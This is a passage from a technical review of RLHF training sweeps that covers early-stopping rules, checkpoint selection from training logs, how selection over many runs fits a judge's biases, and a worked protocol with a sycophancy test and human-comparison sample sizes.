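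| Rule | Declining runs stopped | Reported false stops | Planned compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every RLHF run at 65% | 100% | 64.5% | 31.7% |
| Stop when training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% | 3.2% |
| Stop after two falls (EvalStop) | 99.3% | 1.5% | 9.9% |

EvalStop also reduced wasted compute, the share spent after a run's peak, from 34.5% to 26.9%. Of the runs it stopped, 98.3% were declining.

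The false-stop column needs a correction. Zhang and colleagues describe it as the share of healthy RLHF runs that a rule stops, but by that definition a rule that stops every RLHF run would have a rate of 100%, and the column lists 64.5%. The numbers fit if the denominator also includes the jobs that aren't RLHF. Among healthy RLHF runs alone, EvalStop's rate would be slightly above 2%, which is still low.

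The saving is modest because the rule stops a run only after a second fall. With an evaluation every 15% of the run, a run that peaks at 60% shows its first fall at 75% and its second at 90%, so stopping saves only the last 10%. Evaluating every 5% raised the saving to 24%, and evaluating every 30% cut it to less than 1%. Noise also caused errors. At the highest noise level in the simulation, the program caught only 70% of the declining runs, and 19% of its stops were mistakes.

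Healthy runs in the simulation never level off, although real ones often do. If the true score is flat and the noise is independent, any three consecutive evaluations have a one-in-six chance of being in descending order. Over six evaluations, the rule would stop such a run about half the time. Stopping does little harm if the run has finished improving, but otherwise it loses any later improvement. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is to replay the rule on logs from real training.

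A stopping rule cannot detect a fault that its evaluation doesn't measure. For example, a rule based on the judge's win rate would not have detected the loss of arithmetic ability in SimPO's Llama 3 model.

### Choosing a checkpoint from the training log

In *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) select a checkpoint using data already logged during training, because evaluating every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. For each checkpoint, they rank the training questions from the previous 100 steps by how low a probability the model gave its own answers, averaged per token. They average the rewards on the most uncertain few per cent of questions and select the checkpoint with the highest average. They reason that success on questions that are hard for the model is a better sign of general ability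 than success on easy ones.

The tests used mathematics problems with answers checked by a program, three models of up to about a billion parameters, and three training sets. Testing each model on four benchmarks gave 12 comparisons per training set. The method had the best or joint best score in 6, 9 and 5 of the 12 for the three training sets, ahead of rules that used average training reward, a separate validation set or the last checkpoint.

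That is a good record for a rule that needs almost no extra computation, but the evidence is noisy. For the smallest model trained on GSM8K, the method used the top 3% of questions. At eight questions per step, the score is based on 24 questions. Its developers also chose the percentage for each model by accuracy on MATH-500, one of the four benchmarks in the comparison, which gave the method some advantage there.

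With a learned reward model, this would only change which training rewards count, so it would not be a second measurement. It might even make matters worse, because answers to which the language model assigns low probability may also be unlike the reward model's training data, and the reward model's scores are least reliable on such answers. Averaging over a stretch of training does carry over, and it smooths out steps that score well by chance. Nguyen and colleagues found that averaging over even ten steps captured most of the useful signal.

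*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) is a useful example for anyone reporting a sweep. It proposes a new way to choose where training should branch off alternative solutions to a problem, and compares it with older ways on mathematics and programming across three model families. The main results show each run at its best checkpoint, picked on the same benchmarks the paper reports. An appendix recomputes them under two other rules. One takes the best checkpoint for each benchmark separately, so a single row can combine results from three different models. The other takes the checkpoint at the same step for every run in a group.

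Scoring each method at its peak instead of at a common step added 1.98 points for the older methods and 1.71 for the new ones. The new approach led in mathematics under all three selection rules, but several smaller differences depended on the rule. On one model, two versions of the new method scored 23.3 and 22.2 at their peaks but tied at 21.2 at the common step. On another model, the top method in programming changed.

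The two-point figure applies to those benchmarks and is weak evidence about judge win rates. The check works with any score and needs no new training. It would have usefully supplemented the peak scores that Najafi and Fyshe reported, because a lead that holds under every reasonable selection rule is more believable than one that depends on stopping each method at its peak.

### How a second score wears out

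Every rule so far assumes that the second score stays independent of the first. It may be independent at first, but selection gradually weakens that independence, because keeping the best of 27 runs is best-of-N applied to models instead of answers.

Retesting the winner on new prompts corrects for luck, but not for the judge's bias toward certain styles. Suppose the true quality of 27 runs has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the judge's style bias varies independently across runs with a standard deviation of 3. The judge's scores then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 3²), or 3.6 points. The best of 27 scores about two standard deviations above the average, so the winner appears 7.2 points better than the average run. On average, 4/13 of that lead, or 2.2 points, comes from quality. The other 5 points come from style bias and would remain on new prompts scored by the same judge.

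Scoring the chosen run with a different evaluator would show the smaller lead, provided that evaluator doesn't share the judge's biases. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model as their main evaluator, but it was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it might have made the same errors. They therefore also used a prompted language model that had not been trained on those data.

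People should do the final evaluation, on prompts not used in training or tuning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, likewise recommends held-out human judgements of the final system, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests. People have biases too, as the GPT-4o release showed. But if they rate only a few finalists, and only once, the sweep can fit those biases only through what the reward model learned from earlier raters.

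### A protocol for 27 runs

The following example procedure combines these checks. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tested the full combination. Suppose a developer sweeps three values each of the KL coefficient, the learning rate and the rollout temperature. Before training, the developer sets aside one group of prompts for tuning and another that stays unused until the final comparison.

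**Shortlist.** Each run saves a checkpoint when its KL distance from a shared reference model, measured on a shared set of prompts, first reaches 5, 10 and 20. A judge that was not used to produce the preference data compares each checkpoint with the reference model on 500 tuning prompts, seeing each pair of responses in both orders. The developer converts the verdicts to length-controlled win rates and keeps the three checkpoints with the highest rates at each distance, replacing any that have become worse at mathematics or factual knowledge with the next best.

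When runs are compared at the same distance from the reference, none can win just by having moved further. Judge win rates determine the best settings at each distance, and people will choose the distance, because automated scores have been least reliable for that choice. If the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted applies, it is enough to test distances that double each time. Even if the true peak were halfway between two of them on a log scale, testing only those distances would lose less than 2% of the best possible gain.

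**Sycophancy test.** The nine remaining checkpoints answer factual questions in two versions, one neutral and one in which the user asserts a wrong answer. The developer counts how often each checkpoint accepts the wrong answer on questions it can otherwise answer, and compares this with the reference model. If the reference model accepts the wrong answer 20% of the time, about 1,100 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%. Flattery need not contain a false statement, so the test should also ask for feedback on work the user claims to be proud of. The developer sets the acceptable limit before seeing any results. At each distance, the highest-scoring checkpoint that passes becomes a finalist.

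**Human comparison.** Raters see answers from two finalists to a locked prompt, in random order and without names, and must choose one. They need enough time and reference material to check facts, since the hurried readers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues often accepted wrong answers. The number of comparisons needed for each pair of finalists is

n = [(z₁ · 0.5 + z₂ · √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

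where p is the true share of comparisons that the better model wins, z₁ depends on the significance level and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection. For a single pair at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. Three finalists make three pairs, and dividing the 5% among them raises z₁ to 2.39.

| Meaning of "a 5-point difference" | One pair only | Each of three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The better model wins 55%, not 50% | 783 | 1,045 |
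| The better model wins 52.5% and the other 47.5% | 3,138 | 4,185 |

With the first meaning, the comparison takes 3,135 judgements, or about 157 hours at three minutes each. The three pairs can share 1,045 prompts. Adding raters to the same prompt gives less information than collecting the same number of judgements on new prompts, because raters tend to agree when one model wins easily.

Comparing finalists directly also takes fewer judgements. Telling a 55% win rate from a 50% one takes about 783 judgements if two finalists face each other, but about 3,130 (1,565 per model) if each faces a fixed opponent.

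The developer releases the finalist that beats both others. If there is no clear winner, the finalist with the smallest KL distance is the sensible default, since stopping somewhat early does less harm than overshooting. If the finalist at a distance of 20 wins clearly, the best distance may lie beyond the range, and the sweep needs to cover larger distances. This comparison uses up the locked prompts, so the next one needs new prompts.
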